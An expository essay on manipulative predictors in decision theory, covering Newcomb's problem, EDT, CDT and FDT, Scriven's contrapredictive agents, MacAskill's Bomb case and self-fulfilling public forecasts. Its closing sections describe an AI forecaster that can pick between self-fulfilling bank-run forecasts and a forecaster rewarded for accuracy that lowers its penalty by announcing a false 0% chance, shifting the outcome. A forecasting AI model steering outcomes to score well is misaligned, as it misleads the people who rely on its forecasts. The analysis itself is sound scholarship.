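# Manipulative predictors in decision theory: can an agent be made to believe the opposite of what it will do?

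## Predictors, degrees of belief and three decision theories

In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, a predictor is a being or machine that foresees what someone will believe or do and acts on that knowledge. Philosophers usually assume that it is very accurate and don't specify how it works. It may scan brains, run simulations or simply judge character very well. Suppose such a predictor knows an agent better than she knows herself, and she is walking towards a fork in the road. Can it make her sure that she will go left when she will go right?

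A well-informed predictor could easily deceive an agent about most subjects, for example by giving her a forged map or telling her that the bridge on the left has collapsed. It is harder to deceive her about what she will do next, because she decides that herself. If she is told that she will go left, she may go right out of spite, or go left because she now expects to. She also learns something about where she will go by working out where she wants to go, and a predictor that wants her to be wrong must account for this.

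### Credence and chance

An agent's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Chance is the objective probability of an event, which does not depend on what anyone believes. For example, a gambler can have credence 0.8 that a fair coin will land heads, even though the chance is 0.5.

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a coin whose centre of mass is off. It has come up heads 86 times in 100 tosses, and duplicates of it land heads about 90% of the time. Someone knows all this but remains sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, credence should follow what one takes the chance to be, so her credence in heads should be 0.5. The track record bears on the toss only through what it indicates about the chance,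 and she is already sure of the chance.

The rule has an exception that is important when predictors are involved. In an example from *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, a crystal ball that reliably depicts the future shows a coin landing heads. Anyone who looks into it should have a credence near 1 in heads, though the chance is 0.5. Philosophers call such evidence inadmissible. A reliable predictor's report of what it has foreseen is similar evidence, so an agent who hears it may have good reason to stop matching its credences to the chances.

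### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before she chooses, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy fixes the contents of the opaque box, putting in the million if and only if it predicts that she will take only that box.

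| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower row is better by $1,000, which is a reason to take both boxes. But the million is nearly always there for people who take only one box and nearly never there for people who take both.

Three theories of rational choice resolve the conflict differently. Under all three, the agent should maximise expected utility, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is *if* she performs the act. The theories differ in how they interpret this "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) write the three rules side by side in *Functional Decision Theory*. In their notation, E is an expectation, V is the value of the outcome (here in dollars), a is an act and x is whatever the agent has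 observed so far.

**Evidential decision theory (EDT)** has the agent choose the act on whose performance she would expect the best outcome. She supposes that she has learned of her own act and updates everything else accordingly:

EDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | Act = a, Obs = x]

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

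She takes one box. With these sums, the predictor only has to be more than 50.05% accurate for one-boxing to have the higher expected value by her calculation.

**Causal decision theory (CDT)** counts only what the act brings about and holds fixed what it cannot influence. The formula replaces ordinary conditioning with the "do" operator of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sets the act by hand in the agent's model of the world and lets only the act's effects change:

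CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

The prediction lies in the past, so her credence p that the opaque box is full is the same in both lines:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Whatever p is, both boxes win by $1,000, and she takes both.

**Functional decision theory (FDT)**, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, has the agent choose as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone computes it. Their analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but nobody who understands arithmetic imagines one of them giving a different answer while the other stays as it is. A predictor with a good model of the agent is, on this view, a second calculator:

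FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P stands for the agent's degrees of belief and G for a graph of what depends on what, including logical dependence. The opaque box is 99% likely to be full if her decision procedure yields "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it yields "both". The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so she takes one box.

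EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, as a case without a predictor shows. In this case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The FDT and CDT agents both smoke. The lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning, so the FDT agent has no second instance of her calculation to take into account.

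The right choice in Newcomb's problem remains in dispute. Defenders of CDT answer the taunt that one-boxers end up rich by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can even grant that it would be rational to cultivate a one-boxing disposition beforehand, and still hold that taking only one box, once the boxes are on the table, throws away $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent reasons, and that the agent can choose that act. They acknowledge that their own theory, FDT, is incomplete. Pearl showed how to discover a causal graph from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for the graph of logical dependence that FDT needs. Common sense is enough to draw that graph in Newcomb's problem, but it may not be enough when the predictor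 is more unusual.

### How a predictor gets at an agent

Newcomb's predictor fills a box or leaves it empty, and that is all it does. Others can interfere more closely.

A predictor may read an agent's belief and respond to it. In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber imagines a woman who can read the agent's mind and will snap her fingers if and only if the agent believes that she will. The belief then affects the world without the agent acting. Reaber also considers a predictor that responds before the belief exists, having foreseen the agent's credence long ago and arranged matters to suit it.

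The predictor may also tell the agent, truly or falsely, what it has foreseen or what it has put in the box. The better its record, the harder it is for her to dismiss what it says.

A predictor may also penalize an agent for being in a certain state of mind. In another of Reaber's examples, a mind reader vows to kill the agent if her credence in some proposition comes near 0 or 1, and then offers to tell her whether the proposition is true. The threat has no bearing on whether the proposition is true, but it gives her an excellent reason not to listen. This poses a difficulty for a standard theorem on which an agent never expects to lose by looking at free evidence. Either the theorem fails here, or the evidence does not count as free because learning it would get her killed.

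A predictor can choose which situation an agent faces without interfering with her mind. The classic case is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99% accuracy offers to take her to the city if she honestly promises to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the promise. Once in the city, a CDT agent would refuse to pay because paying would gain her nothing. An EDT agent would also refuse, because she would already know she was safe, and paying would only be evidence that she had lost $1,000. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves them in the desert, and they rarely get the chance to break a promise. An FDT agent would pay, so she can promise honestly, and the driver almost always rescues her.

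The driver responds to the agent's policy, a rule that specifies what she does for each thing she might observe ("if I reach the city, I pay"). Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies instead of single acts. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) bases its definition of FDT on this idea. The agent picks the policy with the best expected result, without first conditioning on what she has already observed. Arriving safely therefore does not change her mind about paying.

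### Beliefs that make themselves true or false

In Reaber's mathematical model of mind reading, a mind reader looks up the agent's credence c in a proposition and then sets the proposition's chance to f(c). The response function f gives the outcome, or its chance, for each belief the agent might hold or each prediction someone might tell her. A fixed point is a belief or prediction x with f(x) = x, so it is still right after the world has responded to it.

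Suppose the agent knows the rule and her own credence c. If f(c) differs from c, she is sure that the chance differs from her credence, which the Principal Principle forbids. Reaber concludes that a rational credence in such a case must be a fixed point of f.

His running example is a student who means to ask a classmate, Laila, for a date. Laila can tell from his manner whether he expects a yes. She might respond in a way that makes his belief self-fulfilling:

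- He believes that she will say yes, and she says yes.
- He does not believe it, and she says no.

Or she might respond in a way that makes it self-defeating:

- He believes that she will say yes, and she says no.
- He does not believe it, and she says yes.

When a belief is self-fulfilling, an agent will be right whether he believes it or not, so the evidence gives him no reason to prefer either attitude. A self-defeating belief makes him wrong either way if he can only believe or not believe. Degrees of belief can solve this second problem. Suppose that when the agent's credence in a yes is c, the chance of a yes is f(c) = 1 − c. A credence of 0.9 then makes the chance 0.1 and a credence of 0.2 makes it 0.8, but a credence of 0.5 makes it 0.5, which matches. A matching credence always exists if f is continuous, but may not if f has jumps.

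The self-defeating case resembles the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true." If the sentence is true, it follows that it is not true, and if it is not true, it follows that it is. Logicians call the liar a fixed point of "not true" because the sentence is equivalent to the statement of its own untruth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains. Neither truth value can be assigned consistently, just as the student cannot keep either attitude once Laila responds. Gaifman (1999), in *Self reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares the liar with a paradox about a choosing agent and treats the contradictions as evidence for a general principle of rational choice. The two cases differ in that the liar threatens logic itself, whereas Laila gives an answer in a consistent world and only the student is in difficulty.

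### What the belief is about

"The predictor controls what she believes" can mean two things that are easy to confuse. It can refer to her beliefs about the predictor and what it has done, such as whether the opaque box is full, or to her beliefs about her own act, such as whether she will take both boxes. The question about the fork in the road concerns her beliefs about her own act.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's credence about her own act determines her credence about the contents of the opaque box, provided she trusts the predictor's 99% record. Let c be her credence that she will take one box. Her credence that the opaque box is full is then p = 0.99c + 0.01(1 − c). If a CDT agent is sure that she will take both boxes, p = 0.01, and she values taking one box at $10,000 and taking both at $11,000. If she is sure that she will take only one, p = 0.99, and the values are $990,000 and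 $991,000. Both values are $980,000 higher in the second case, but she still prefers to take both boxes.

That fits *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), which argues that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always a fallacy, and that neither CDT nor EDT licenses it, because an act's probability is not used to calculate its expected utility. In CDT, though, the probability can still affect the calculation through p, and it is harmless here only because taking both boxes is better at every value of p. For EDT, the problem arises when the agent is certain of what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares, crediting the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, point out that an EDT agent who is already certain of taking both boxes cannot calculate the expected utility of taking one, because she would have to condition on something she gives probability 0. She therefore drops that option and takes both.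 A predictor able to plant such certainties could make her do anything, but each planted belief would come true.

Lying to an agent about the box also fails to make her wrong about what she will do. A CDT agent who is convinced that the million is there takes both boxes, as she would have anyway. An EDT agent who is convinced beyond doubt switches to taking both, because her act can no longer give her any news about the million. Her belief about the box may be false, and it has changed what she does, but if she can follow her own reasoning, she knows what she is about to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about the ordinary version of the problem: clear-headed followers of CDT will be nearly certain that they take both boxes, clear-headed followers of FDT will be nearly certain that they take one, and both will be right. To make an agent sure that she will go left when she will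 in fact go right, a predictor has to keep her from finishing that reasoning or arrange things so that reaching the conclusion changes it.

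## An agent that is shown the prediction and can defy it

In the simplest case, the predictor tells the agent what she will do before she does it. She comes to a fork in the road, and the predictor announces either "You will go left" or "You will go right." With two possible announcements and two possible acts, her act can depend on the announcement in four ways. Each is a response function, and an announcement comes true only if it is a fixed point of the agent's function.

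| Response function | She hears "left" | She hears "right" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | goes left | goes left | "left" |
| Always right | goes right | goes right | "right" |
| Comply | goes left | goes right | both |
| Defy | goes right | goes left | neither |

The predictor has no influence over an agent who always goes left. It can send the complier down either road, and any prediction it announces to her will be true because she does what it says. The defier does the opposite, so every prediction it announces to her is false. She is still as easy to steer as the complier, because the predictor only has to name the road it doesn't want her to take.

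An agent's response function may follow from what she wants. Suppose that going left is worth $5 to her and going right is worth $8, and that someone offers her $4 for proving the predictor wrong. If she hears "right", going right brings $8 but going left brings $9, so she goes left. If she hears "left", going right brings $12, so she goes right. The offer has made her a defier. If the $4 were for proving the predictor right, she would comply with either prediction. If she were offered only $2 for proving it wrong, she would go right whatever she heard. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls an agent "contrapredictive" if surprising the predictor is worth more to her than the largest difference in value between her options, which is $3 in this example.

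It isn't hard to predict a defier in secret. Anyone who knows her character and overhears the predictor say "left" can privately predict "right" and be correct. The predictor can also announce one thing and privately expect the other, so only announced predictions are bound to fail. With more than two roads, an eavesdropper learns less. If the predictor names one road out of a hundred, the eavesdropper can conclude only that she will take one of the other ninety-nine.

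### Working out a prediction that nobody has announced

Even a box with two lamps can defy predictions, if someone wires it to light the left lamp when it receives the input "right" and the right lamp when it receives "left". Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst asks what would happen if such a device met a Laplacean intelligence, a being that knows the laws and initial conditions of a deterministic world and so, it seems, could foresee everything in it. This is the paradox of predictability. Dorst thinks that philosophers have underestimated it and that the existing solutions fail.

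In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács uses the paradox to try to refute scientific determinism. Scriven draws the more cautious conclusion that determinism does not imply total predictability. In his view, exact laws may still govern what the defier does, and someone may be able to explain her choice completely afterwards. The box with two lamps supports Scriven's view. Its behaviour follows from its wiring and its input, and an onlooker can foresee it, but nobody can feed the box a true prediction of its own output.

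Scriven also argues for something stronger, which would threaten secret predictions too. Suppose that the agent has all the information that the predictor is using, and enough computing power to draw the same conclusions from it before she has to choose. Then she doesn't need to hear the prediction. His proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the information implies that she will go left, and that she will in fact go left.
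2. She has the same information, so she works out that the predictor expects her to go left.
3. She would rather surprise it than have either road, so she goes right.
4. This contradicts the first step. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all.

Secrecy would not help the predictor in that case, because it would have no prediction to hide. As Scriven puts it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." He distinguishes this strategy from the easier one of tossing a coin, which also frustrates predictors but leaves them a one-in-two chance of guessing right.

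One objection is that if a psychologist knew everything about Scriven, Scriven would have to do what the psychologist predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment. Someone guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. An all-knowing psychologist would also have had to say "left" or "right", so each guess had a one in two chance of matching what the psychologist would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024. Scriven has defied every announcement, so he has almost certainly defied at least one that the psychologist would have made. This shows that he can do the opposite of what he hears, which he admits is fairly trivial, but not that he could work out a prediction nobody had told him.

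Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, find the mistake in that step. To foresee what the agent will do, the predictor has to follow her calculations, which include her attempt to reproduce the predictor's. How much computing each of them needs therefore depends on how much the other does. For any given agent, a predictor with enough computing power could finish, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Scriven needs both to finish against each other. That doesn't follow, just as two numbers can't each be larger than the other even though every number has a larger one.

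If the predictor finishes its calculation and the agent does not finish hers, she never learns the prediction, and it is correct. If she has more computing power, the predictor runs out of time and has to guess. Lewis and Richardson also consider an agent with no limit, who delays her choice until she finishes. If an unlimited agent is possible, so is an unlimited predictor. If either finished, the other could too, and Scriven's hidden premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

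They defend the predictor by arguing that the agent may be unable to reproduce its prediction. They do not rely on the more obvious trick of having the predictor work out a prediction and then reverse it. That would fail because the agent in Scriven's argument reproduces and defies the predictor's final answer, however many reversals came before it. Scriven's proof shows that for every predictor there is some agent who could evade it, not that some agent could evade every predictor. A predictor that can out-compute the agent, as predictors in decision theory usually can, is safe from her as long as it does not reveal its prediction.

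The predictor may also let the agent think that she has discovered its prediction. Scriven concedes that a contrapredictive agent is predictable if she is wrong about what the predictor knows. Suppose the predictor leaves a file for her to find, which implies that she will go left. She goes right to spite the predictor, as it intended. She has a false belief about the prediction, but she knows that she is going right.

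### Believing the announcement

Suppose the predictor says "left" and the agent is going to go right. The announcement can make her believe that she will go left only if she trusts it and is wrong about how she responds to it. Without trust, she has no reason to believe what she hears. If she knows how she responds, she can work out that she goes right on hearing "left".

An agent might meet both conditions because she thinks she is easily led when she is stubborn. She hears "left", expects to go left, and takes the road on the right as she always does. Or she may be a defier who has never noticed it, and who becomes irritated enough to defy the prediction only when she reaches the fork. A complier who trusts the announcement will correctly believe it. A defier who knows she is one will hear "left" and correctly conclude that she will go right.

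Each successful deception of this kind requires a false announcement, which makes the predictor less credible. It therefore has to build its reputation by telling the truth to other people, or to the same person about other things. The agent's false belief must also last until she acts. It is disputed whether anyone can have a credence about an act while still choosing it, and Scriven reports that D. M. MacKay thought people could not believe an observer's predictions of their choices. If MacKay was right, the predictor would have to deceive her before or after she deliberates.

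A true announcement can produce a false belief about what someone else will do. In another of Scriven's examples, a host tells a friend that he will give a party for him tomorrow evening and that the friend will not be able to predict it. The friend reasons that he could predict any party the host had promised, so an unpredictable one is impossible and there will be no party. The host then gives the party, and it surprises the friend as promised. The friend can be misled this way because his conclusion doesn't affect what the host does. At the fork, the agent's conclusion would be about her own act, and she could still change that conclusion by deciding what to do.

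In *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), Gallow considers an agent who can have either $1 or $100. An oracle that she has excellent reason to trust tells her that she will take the $1. The oracle gets its knowledge from the future, so the events it foretells cause its prophecies. Gallow thinks the agent should take the $100. The prophecy hasn't changed what she wants or what she would get from each choice.

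The agent might protest that taking the $1 was inevitable because she knew she would do it. Gallow replies that something can be known without being inevitable. He compares her to someone who knows that he will stay in bed and miss an important meeting. That knowledge doesn't give him a good reason to stay in bed, because if he got up he would no longer know that he was going to miss the meeting. The agent can likewise start to seriously consider taking the $100, form the intention to take it and watch herself carry it out. As she does, she should grow more confident that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered the prophecy. Her belief that she would take the $1 is therefore true if she takes it, and if she instead deliberates as Gallow advises and takes the $100, she loses that belief along the way.

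Gallow argues against the philosopher Reuben Stern, on whose theory an agent holds her foreknowledge fixed while she compares her options. Stern imagines someone who would enjoy smoking and learns that a future medical test will find her lungs blackened. He thinks she may as well smoke, since she already knows the result. Gallow objects that if smoking is the only likely cause of black lungs, her decision to smoke makes the result true and may kill her. He then applies Stern's rule to the choice between $1 and $100. Suppose the oracle tells the agent only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed while she imagines taking the $1, she still ends up $100 richer, so the rule permits her to take it. This is a strong objection, because she could have had the $100 just by choosing it.

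An oracle can influence what an agent does without mentioning the act. In Gallow's version of the Pauper's Problem, a pauper about to go into battle can spend his life's savings on armour, which would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow assigns a value of 11 to surviving with the savings, 10 to surviving without them, 1 to dying with them and 0 to dying without them.

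Let c be the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour. If he is going to buy it, the prophecy assures him that buying leads to survival, worth 10. Going without would have given him a 10% chance of 11 and a 90% chance of 1, which averages 2. If he isn't going to buy it, the prophecy assures him that going without leads to survival, worth 11, while buying would have given him a 90% chance of 10, which averages 9. CDT weighs these values by his credence:

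- Buying: 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c
- Not buying: 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 1/5, and not buying is better if it is below. The oracle has told him the truth about the battle, but what CDT recommends depends on what he expects to do. A predictor that could move his expectation above or below 1/5 would determine whether he buys the armour, and his belief about whether he would buy it would come true. Gallow regards this sensitivity to the agent's expectations as a fault in CDT, but one that also appears in cases without foreknowledge.

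### When the boxes are transparent

The predictor can also reveal its prediction through its actions. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. On the usual description, the predictor puts the million in if and only if it predicts that she will take only that box. Seeing the million is then like being told "You will take one box", and seeing an empty box is like being told "You will take both."

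MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can make this description false. Suppose her policy is to take one box only if the million is absent. If the predictor expects her to take one box, it puts the million in, and she takes both. If it expects her to take both, it leaves the million out, and she takes one. She is the defier from the fork, and the predictor cannot be right about her even 99% of the time.

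The philosopher Christopher Meacham dealt with this by stipulating that agents may not follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor predicts. On their description, it puts the million in if and only if it predicts that she would take one box *on seeing the million there*. This is a question about her policy, and it has an answer for every agent:

| Her policy | Correct predictions on the usual description | The box on the repaired description |
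|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever she sees | "one box" | full |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | "both" | empty |
| One box only if the million is there | either | full |
| One box only if the million is absent | neither | empty |

On the repaired description, the defier finds the box empty and takes only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind. The predictor is still right about her, because it predicted that she would take both boxes if she saw the million, and she would have. The repair also rules out something the usual description allows with an agent who takes one box only if the million is there. The predictor could leave that agent's box empty, watch her take both, and claim a correct prediction.

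When a CDT agent sees the million, it takes both boxes as usual. So does an EDT agent, because it can already see what they contain. The predictor foresees this and almost always leaves the million out, so with 99% accuracy these agents win $11,000 on average. An FDT agent takes one box if it sees the million, and wins $990,010 on average. That is $10 more than it would expect in the ordinary version, because in the 1% of cases where the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty, the agent can see this and take the $1,000. As MacDermott and colleagues observe, CDT and EDT agents would commit to the same policy beforehand if they could.

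The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses this case to explain his objection to FDT. An agent who sees $1,000 in one box and $1 million in the other would get all of it by taking both, and under CDT, that is what she considers. Under FDT, she considers what would happen if FDT recommended taking both, in which case the million would probably not be there. Schwarz is right that agents don't ordinarily ask this about their options, and the case for asking it depends on the agents who do so being the ones who find the million.

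### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice. It put the bomb in Left if it predicted she would take Right, and left the box empty if it predicted she would take Left. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

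CDT and EDT agents take Right and pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left because if her decision procedure yields "Left" now, it also yielded "Left" in the simulation, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill adds that she is the last person in the universe and that nobody will ever predict her again, so she can't justify burning to death by some later benefit of being someone who takes Left.

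A CDT or EDT agent goes Right if there is a bomb in Left, and Left if there isn't, so she complies with either prediction. A malicious predictor could therefore make this complier pay $100 by predicting Right. FDT's argument works most directly if the simulated agent saw the same bomb and read the same note. Then an agent whose policy is to take Left despite the bomb will meet it once in a trillion trillion cases, while an agent whose policy is to take Right will pay $100 nearly every time. Taking Left has the better expected value unless she would pay more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to avoid that death, in which case FDT also recommends Right.

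The predictor does not deceive the agent about her own act under any of the three theories. The CDT and EDT agents read the note, expect to take Right, and do so. The FDT agent reads it, knows the prediction is wrong, and takes Left, expecting to die.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and the payoff of each act should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle, and that a similar one would hold for near-certainty. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that someone disposed to take Left will almost never find a bomb there. It quotes a commenter who compares MacAskill's judgement to calling the passengers on a crashed plane morons for having boarded, when they should be judged by what they knew at the time.

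The comparison leaves out what makes Bomb hard, because the agent can see the bomb, while the passengers did not know that their plane would crash. In the discussion under the essay, a defender of policy-based decision theories argues that the agent shouldn't take what she sees at face value. The defender's reason is that the predictor had to work out how she would respond to a bomb whether or not it ever placed one, so the scene may be almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination". Another commenter replies that if something is happening to him, it is real by definition. MacAskill's case stipulates that the bomb is there. The defender can still deny that the agent should reason from that fact alone, but then the disagreement is about whether she should choose an act given what she sees or choose a policy as if she had not yet looked.

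FDT's advice also depends on how the predictor made its prediction. MacAskill imagines a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. Under FDT, this is a mere correlation, like the one in the smoking case, so the agent should take both boxes. The *Defense* accepts this. By the same reasoning, if the predictor in Bomb had based its prediction on nationality, an FDT agent would pay the $100.

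MacAskill suspects that FDT and its rivals address different questions. CDT and EDT assess acts, whereas the claim that FDT agents end up richer is about which decision procedure is best to have, and a good procedure may occasionally produce a terrible act. The *Defense* largely agrees with this description. Its author wants the theory that earns an agent the most over her lifetime, and is willing to accept the act in Bomb to get it.

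## A public forecast that changes what it forecasts

At the fork in the road, one person could make every announcement about her false by defying it. A forecaster who makes a prediction about thousands of people is in a better position, because those people don't all react in the same way. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) asked whether a public prediction can be right if the people it concerns change their behaviour when they hear it. They modelled a market in which suppliers respond to a published price forecast. Also in 1954, Herbert Simon, another economist, asked the same question about election forecasts.

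Suppose a candidate would get 58% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some of her supporters stay at home if they think she will win easily, so her share falls as the forecast rises. If a newspaper forecasts a share of p, she gets f(p) = 0.66 − 0.2p. The newspaper's pollsters know about the 58%, but if they published it, she would get 54.4% and they would be wrong. A forecast of 55% would be correct, because she would then get 55%.

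### When a correct forecast exists

The newspaper needs a fixed point, a forecast p with f(p) = p. Simon's answer was that there always is one if f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast changes the vote by as little as one likes. For a single number between 0 and 1, the proof takes a few lines:

1. Let d(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast.
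2. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, so d(0) is at least 0.
3. A forecast of 1 can't be too low, so d(1) is at most 0.
4. If f is continuous, so is d. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 0 must equal 0 somewhere in between. At that point f(p) = p.

With three or more candidates, a forecast is a list of vote shares, and the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. By this theorem, every continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex region of n-dimensional space into itself has a fixed point. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The possible vote shares of three candidates form a triangle, which is such a region.

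The theorem does not apply if many voters change what they do at the same forecast percentage. Suppose the candidate's wavering supporters notice only whether the newspaper puts her ahead. If it forecasts more than 50%, they stay at home and she gets 48%. Otherwise they turn out and she gets 56%, so any forecast the newspaper could publish is wrong.

In a medical example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% therefore lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%, so no forecast is correct. If engineers train a program on the results by repeatedly correcting its errors, its forecasts keep moving back and forth across the threshold.

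*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's use of Brouwer's theorem is misplaced. The cosmologist John D. Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education* that the theorem cannot be applied to discrete systems such as choices. A real electorate's response function is indeed not continuous, since nobody can cast half a vote, but this matters little if voters switch at different forecasts. If there are 10,000 voters and no two of them switch at the same forecast, the function moves in steps of one vote, and some forecast is within one vote of the result. The objection is much more serious when a large group switches together, as in the hospital.

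Even when a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the forecast. If half the electorate voted as if the newspaper had published nothing, the candidate's vote share would be 0.62 − 0.1p, and the correct forecast would be about 56.4% instead of 55%.

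Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a more general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Simon's theorem refutes the claim that a public forecast must always defeat itself, but it does not guarantee a correct forecast in every model of a society.

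### A choice between true forecasts

Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits.

If everyone is a hermit and the response is continuous, there is exactly one fixed point, because f(p) falls as p rises and can equal p only once. Trackers make f(p) rise with p, so there may be several fixed points. In Palacio-Vera's model, people also revise their expectations after each mistake. If there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. With trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even if no correct private forecast was possible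 beforehand, so the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the forecast before they decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published chance of a run is p, the true chance is

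f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so all three are fixed points. The newspaper can announce a 10% or a 90% chance of a run and be right either way. It could honestly publish either forecast, although the choice would matter a great deal to the depositors.

A forecaster in this position can influence what people believe without deceiving anyone. Readers who trust the newspaper's announcement of 90% are right, and they would also have been right to trust an announcement of 10%. This influence would not show in the newspaper's record, since a run would follow about nine in ten of its 90% announcements. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* notes a similar problem with unemployment forecasts, where a seemingly accurate prediction that someone is at high risk can be self-fulfilling.

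The newspaper could also reach one of these forecasts without choosing it. Suppose it keeps replacing its forecast with the chance that the last one produced. A forecast of 0.5 moves to 0.476 and then down towards 0.1, while a forecast of 0.7 moves to 0.718 and then up towards 0.9. The forecast stays at 0.6 only if it starts exactly there. An arbitrary first guess can therefore determine whether the bank will probably survive or probably fail.

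### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

A forecaster may also care about being rewarded. Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting earns the best expected score if the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes there is no such effect, and that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956. If the forecast does affect the outcome, a reward for accuracy can lead a forecaster away from the only correct forecast.

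Suppose a charity is raising money for a clinic, and people give more readily if they expect the appeal to succeed. If a forecaster announces that the chance of success is p, the true chance becomes q = 0.2 + 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.4. The forecaster pays a penalty equal to the squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the appeal succeeds and p² if it fails. On average this comes to

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

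The term (p − q)² measures how far the announcement is from the true chance. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the appeal is, and is largest when success and failure are equally likely. If the forecaster could not affect q, it would control only the first term, and announcing q would be best. Here, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the appeal more predictable.

| Announced chance | True chance | Unpredictability | Mismatch | Average penalty |
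|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Substituting 0.2 + 0.5p for q simplifies the average penalty to 0.2 + 0.1p, which is lowest when the forecaster announces 0. The penalty is then 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the honest forecast of 0.4. Announcing that the appeal has no chance halves its chance of success from 40% to 20%, so the announcement misleads anyone who believes it. A reader who knew the response function could work out that the true chance was 20%, but if enough donors did this, they would respond differently and the function would change.

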